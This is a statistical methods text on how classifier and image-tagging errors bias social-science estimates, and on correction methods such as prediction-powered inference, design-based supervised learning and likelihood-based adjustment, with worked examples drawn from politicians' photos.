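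Errors in one predictor can also make another appear to have an effect. In the following example, a picture of a woman gets 100 extra likes, and the politician's own gender makes no difference. Congresswomen show women in 60% of their pictures and congressmen in 20%. A service tags half the pictures of women and never tags a picture without one. Among the untagged pictures, 43% of those from congresswomen still show women, compared with 11% of those from congressmen, so congresswomen's untagged pictures get about 32 more likes on average. A regression that controls for the tag would attribute part of this difference to the politician's gender.

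Differential error, meaning error that depends on another variable in the analysis, can distort results more. Suppose professional dress appears in 40% of women politicians' pictures and 35% of men's, and a service recognises it in 60% of those women's pictures and 80% of those men's. With a false-positive rate of 2% for both groups, the measured shares are 25% for women and 29% for men, which reverses the true difference.

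Differential error is easier to overlook when the tag is a predictor. For example, protest pictures might average 200 shares, the same as other pictures, while the service tags only the more dramatic half, which averages 300. If protests make up a tenth of the collection, tagged pictures will average about 105 more shares than untagged ones. The researcher would wrongly conclude that protests attract attention, because the service missed the less dramatic protest pictures.

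TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found that classifier errors could both create a spurious effect and hide a real one in a dataset of 448,000 online comments. They used Perspective, a Google-affiliated tool that rates how toxic a comment is. It was 92% accurate, but it wrongly flagged comments more often when the writer mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. When toxicity was the outcome, the automatic labels produced a small negative effect of likes that the human labels didn't show. When toxicity was a predictor, a real relationship between likes and mentions of identity seemed to disappear.

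Tagging errors can distort results even when the tags are highly accurate. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* (Maranca, Chung and colleagues) reports that small errors in highly accurate image-labeling systems can likewise cause substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals.

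Few researchers have corrected their results for classifier errors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that classified text automatically. Of these, 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, 19% said that the classifier made mistakes, and one study corrected its results.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that needs no separate estimates of recall or the false-positive rate. The researcher calculates the tagged share in the uncoded images, measures in the reference sample how far the tags are off on average, and subtracts the error:

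$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{uncoded}}t_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{coded}}(t_j-y_j)$$

Here $t$ is 1 if an image has the tag, $y$ is 1 if the human coders saw the thing the tag names, $N$ is the number of uncoded images and $n$ is the number of coded ones.

In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 images, half show women. People code a random sample of 1,000 and by chance find women in 520. The service tagged 134 of those 520 and 5 of the other 480 as showing women, or 13.9% of the sample. It tagged 13.4% of the 99,000 uncoded images the same way. The estimated share of images showing women is 13.4% − (13.9% − 52.0%), or 51.5%.

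The human codes alone would have given 52%. The tags helped a little because the sample had a slightly higher share of tagged images than the rest of the collection, which suggested that it had too many women. Tags from a more accurate service would be much stronger evidence of this. With a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the service would tag 49.9% of this sample and 48% of the other images, and the estimate would be 48.0% − (49.9% − 52.0%), or 50.1%.

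The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{t-y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_t}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{t-y}$ is the variance of the tagging errors and $\sigma^2_t$ is the variance of the tags. With 99,000 uncoded images, the second term is tiny. The precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many images people code and how much the tagging errors vary.

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. The table compares the methods for 1,000 coded images out of 100,000, using the true error rates. It includes a refinement called PPI++.

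| Method | Recall 25.8%, false positives 1% | Recall 95%, false positives 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, same 1,000 images | 0.041 | 0.0059 |
| Human codes alone | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.0156 | 0.0057 |
| PPI++ | 0.0147 | 0.0056 |

With Google's error rates for women, applying prediction-powered inference to 99,000 tagged images adds as much precision as coding 28 more images by hand. Bosch and colleagues' coder worked at 52 images an hour, so this saves about half an hour of work. With the accurate service, the result is as precise as if people had coded about 7,800 images, which saves about 130 hours.

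With the weak tags, the Rogan-Gladen formula does much worse than ignoring the tags. It uses the coded images only to estimate recall and the false-positive rate, and leaves out the most useful information in them, which is how many contain women. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the formula is always less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the labels are perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, using a language model's guesses at the choices and people's actual choices for a random 10%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them almost uninformative, while those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

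*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, $\lambda$, for how much to rely on the tags:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{coded}}+\lambda\,(\bar t_{\text{uncoded}}-\bar t_{\text{coded}})$$

A weight of 0 ignores the tags, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is about 0.53 for the weak tags in the table and 0.93 for the accurate ones. If the false-positive rate for women were 2% instead of 1%, the original method would be slightly less precise than the human codes alone. PPI++ is essentially never worse than either, so there is little reason to use the original method.

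The same idea works for regressions. When the tag is the outcome, the researcher runs the regression on the uncoded images, runs it again on the coded images with the tagging error $t-y$ as the outcome, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. In the professional dress example, the tags showed 25% for women and 29% for men when the true shares were 40% and 35%. A reference sample would show that the tags were too low by about 15 points for women and six for men, and subtracting these errors restores the women's real lead of five points.

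Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how the predictions go wrong, but they do assume that the coded and uncoded images come from the same population, which random sampling guarantees. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions also must not depend on the data used for the correction. A researcher who used half of the reference sample to choose a threshold should therefore correct the results with the other half.

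The number of images to code depends on the tags. Dell and Rambachan write that a couple of hundred high-quality codes are often enough for a yes-or-no category if the predictions are reasonably accurate. That is optimistic for comparisons between groups, because if women politicians posted a fifth of the images, a random sample of 200 would include only about 40 of theirs.

### Design-based supervised learning

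A simple random sample is wasteful when the subject is rare. In the invented collection of 100,000 images, about 2% showed protests, and coding a larger fraction of the tagged images than of the untagged ones took much less work. Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, can use such a sample directly.

It starts with a model that predicts the human code from the tags and anything else the researcher knows about an image. To keep the predictions independent of the codes they will be compared with, the researcher splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. Each image then gets a corrected value, called a pseudo-outcome:

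$$\tilde y_i=\hat g_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i-\hat g_i)$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is the prediction, $R_i$ is 1 if people coded the image and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that they would code it. An uncoded image keeps its prediction, while a coded image gets its prediction plus a correction, which is the error (the human code minus the prediction) multiplied by $1/\pi_i$, the number of images it stands for.

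In the protest example, people coded 1,000 of the 95,000 images with no protest score and found one protest. Each coded image stands for 95. If the model predicts 0.001 for every image in this group, the corrected values are 0.001 for each uncoded image, 94.906 for the protest and −0.094 for each of the other 999 coded images. They add up to 95 protests. They would still add up to 95 if the model had predicted 0.01 for every image, because a higher prediction lowers the total for the coded images by exactly as much as it raises the total for the uncoded ones.

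A corrected value such as −0.094 makes no sense for a single image, which either shows a protest or doesn't. But the researcher can use the corrected values as the outcome in an ordinary regression, and the coefficients will be right on average.

The main assumption is that the researcher knows every image's probability of being coded and that none is zero. This rules out the common shortcut of having people check only the tagged images. Dell and Rambachan make the same objection to choosing texts by keyword, because errors in texts with the keyword may reveal little about errors in the rest.

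Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 text datasets. In one about misinformation, a language model was right 78% of the time, but shares estimated directly from its labels were off by nine percentage points on average, and their 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true share. With 100 human codes, the corrected estimates had almost no bias, and 96% of their intervals contained the true share. Their typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human codes alone. In another dataset, about toxic language, the model was right only 57% of the time, and correction barely improved on the human codes alone, with a typical error of 4.9 points compared with 5.0.

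These tests used labels as outcomes, and Egami and colleagues say their method did not yet cover labels used as predictors. According to Dell and Rambachan, Carlson and Dell (2025) extended this kind of correction to machine-made predictors and to regressions with machine-made variables as both outcomes and predictors.

### Modelling the errors directly

TeBlunthuis and colleagues take a different route, which they call maximum likelihood adjustment. The researcher writes down a model of how the tags go wrong and estimates it together with the regression of interest. Suppose $X$ is whether a picture shows a woman, $W$ is the tag, $Y$ is the number of likes and $Z$ is the party of the politician. A coded picture contributes

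$$P(Y\mid X,Z)\;P(W\mid X,Y,Z)\;P(X\mid Z)$$

to the likelihood. The first factor is the regression, the second describes the tagging errors, and the third is how often each party's pictures show women. For an uncoded picture, $X$ is unknown, so the method adds up the same product over both possibilities:

$$\sum_{x\in\{0,1\}}P(Y\mid x,Z)\;P(W\mid x,Y,Z)\;P(x\mid Z)$$

In the collection where half the pictures show women, an untagged picture has a 43% chance of showing a woman. If the picture also has 500 likes, and that number is twice as common among pictures of women, the chance rises to 60%. The method uses this information for every uncoded picture and finds the coefficients that best fit all the data. When the tag is the outcome, the third factor drops out.

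Because $Y$ appears in the model of the tagging errors, the method can handle a service that finds popular pictures more easily. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared it with three older corrections in four simulations, with errors in the predictor or the outcome that were either random or systematic. In one simulation, a classifier with 74% accuracy made errors that depended on the outcome, and the uncorrected effect had the wrong sign. Their method was the only one that worked in all four. (The paper's overview table also credits multiple imputation, which fills in the missing codes repeatedly, with handling random errors in an outcome, but its own simulation found the opposite.)

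The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is, because the simulated data fitted its assumptions. It also left out prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. The correction works less well if the researcher leaves an important variable out of the error model. Sampling-based methods are safer because a random sample with known selection probabilities protects against mistakes in the model. The likelihood method is most attractive when human codes are scarce and the researcher has good reason to think the errors follow a simple pattern.

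TeBlunthuis and colleagues also advise researchers, whatever method they use, to analyse the human codes alone first, because these may already answer the question. Researchers should then check whether the errors depend on other variables in the analysis, and report both the corrected and the uncorrected results.

### Politicians as the unit of analysis

Sometimes the predictor is an average over many pictures, such as the share of a senator's images that show a flag. Dell and Rambachan recommend correcting each average first. What remains is random noise, for which a standard adjustment exists. Noise in a predictor multiplies its coefficient by

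$$\frac{\sigma^2_x}{\sigma^2_x+\sigma^2_e}$$

where $\sigma^2_x$ is the real variance between senators and $\sigma^2_e$ is the variance of the noise. If the real shares have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 5, the factor is 100/125, or 0.8, and the researcher divides the coefficient by 0.8. Without the first correction, this adjustment could make things worse, because it would treat a systematic tendency to miss flags as noise.

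The method needs either accurate tags or many coded pictures. With ten coded pictures per senator, estimates from the human codes alone could be off by 15 points for any one senator.

### Getting more from the same human codes

A yes-or-no tag discards information. At a threshold of 0.7, an image with a "woman" score of 0.65 and one with a score of 0.02 both count as untagged, although the first is much more likely to show a woman. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that keeping a language model's full set of probabilities, instead of only its top answer, can make a corrected regression considerably more precise. Researchers can use the stored confidence scores from a tagging service in the same way. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the human codes correct them too.

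Correction also reduces the temptation to try tools until one gives the desired answer. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), described by Dell and Rambachan, Baumann and colleagues repeated labelling tasks from 21 published studies and could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant by rewording the prompt a few times. After a proper correction, two tools should give the same answer apart from chance, and the better tool should give it more precisely. If the corrected results still differ by much more than their margins of error, something has gone wrong with the sample or the correction.

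*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) comes with worked examples of two free packages, `ppi_py` for prediction-powered inference and `dsl` for design-based supervised learning. TeBlunthuis and colleagues offer their method as a free, experimental R package, `misclassificationmodels`.

### Correcting without human codes

Several recent papers try to do without a reference sample. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses three or more imperfect labels for each item, from people or different models. The classic version of this idea dates from the 1970s. If three labellers each do better than chance and their mistakes are unrelated, researchers can use the pattern of agreement among them to estimate how often each one is wrong.

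The second condition, that the systems' errors are unrelated, is a problem because Toups and colleagues found that commercial systems share many of their errors. A method that assumed unrelated errors would count many of these shared mistakes as correct answers. Dell and Rambachan expect language models, which share designs and training data, to share errors too, and cite evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They suggest assuming a limited amount of overlap in errors and reporting a range of possible results.

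*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) splits the input data and has the model measure each part separately, so that one measurement can correct for noise in the other. For example, a researcher could randomly split a senator's photographs into two halves and measure the share of flag pictures in each. This removes noise from the choice of pictures, but not errors the service makes in both halves, such as overlooking small flags.

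These methods make sense for collections that nobody can code, for example because only the tags survive. A researcher who still has the pictures is better off coding a few hundred of them.

### Are biased tags usable?

Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that systematic bias makes tagging services "unsuitable for gender-related analyses". The statisticians seem to say the opposite. Egami and colleagues guarantee valid results even if the labels are "arbitrarily biased", and Dell and Rambachan say that even arbitrarily bad predictions do not harm a properly corrected estimate.

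Much of this disagreement is about what the researcher does with the tags. Schwemmer and colleagues discuss tags that are analysed without correction, and they are right about those. None of the statistical papers defends comparing the raw figures of 13.4% and 23.8%.

Their own study could have used design-based supervised learning to estimate how often congresswomen and congressmen post pictures of children, a question that the tag "girl" left open. Crowd workers had already recorded which images in a weighted sample of the tweets showed children, and the method could have combined these codes with the sampling probabilities.

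The more practical objection is that correction makes biased tags safe without making them informative. For women in the tweeted images, nearly all the information in the corrected estimate comes from the human coders. Dell and Rambachan give a formula, due to Broska and colleagues, for how many coded images a corrected estimate is worth:

$$n_0=n\times\frac{N_{\text{all}}}{n+(N_{\text{all}}-n)(1-\rho^2)}$$

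Here $n$ is the number of coded images, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the size of the whole collection and $\rho$ is the correlation between the tags and the human codes. Suppose a researcher codes 1,000 images out of 100,000. Adding Google's "woman" tag, which has a correlation of 0.36, makes the estimate as precise as coding 1,151 images without tags. Adding the accurate service's tags, which have a correlation of 0.94, makes it as precise as coding about 8,100. A researcher can calculate this gain from a small pilot and decide whether the tags are worth paying for.

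Correction is also impractical for the kind of search that produced many of the gendered findings from Twitter. Schwemmer and colleagues compared all the tags in the collection to find those that differed most between women and men. To correct such a list, people would have to code the sample for every tag on it. The original conclusion about exploring hundreds of tags at once therefore still holds, and any pattern found this way needs its own human-coded check.

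A biased tag can be used to answer a question about gender if people have coded a random sample of the images for that question, but it is worth using only if it agrees fairly well with their coding. The tags that Schwemmer and colleagues tested would have met the first condition for counts of men and women, but only barely the second.

### What correction cannot repair

All these methods move the result towards what the human coders would have found if they had coded everything, so if the coders are wrong, the corrected result will be wrong too. Suppose coders notice 98% of the men but only 90% of the women, perhaps because more of the women are in the background. In a collection where both appear in half the images, the corrected shares will approach 49% and 45%, with narrow confidence intervals and a false gap of four points. TeBlunthuis and colleagues assume that human coders make no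 errors, and Egami and colleagues list inaccurate human codes among their method's limits. Dell and Rambachan advise coding fewer images, but very carefully. This is sound advice, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval without correcting mistakes the coders share.

Correction also doesn't fix a badly defined construct. If the codebook counts any picture of a politician with a dog as showing private life, the corrected share will be an accurate estimate of pictures with dogs, including work-related ones such as a visit to a police kennel. Similarly, a corrected count of women estimates how many people the coders perceived as women.

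Correction also can't recover images that were never collected. Twitter's download limit kept some early images out of the Congress study, and coding the remaining images wouldn't show what was in them.

The correction also applies only to the period and model that the reference sample covers, so researchers need newly coded images when the model changes.

Finally, the corrected result describes groups of images, not individual ones. It may show that half of the images in a collection contain women when the service has tagged only 13.4% of them that way, but it doesn't show which untagged images contain women. With a recall of 25.8%, a historian who searches an archive by tag for every photograph of a woman will still miss about three-quarters of them.
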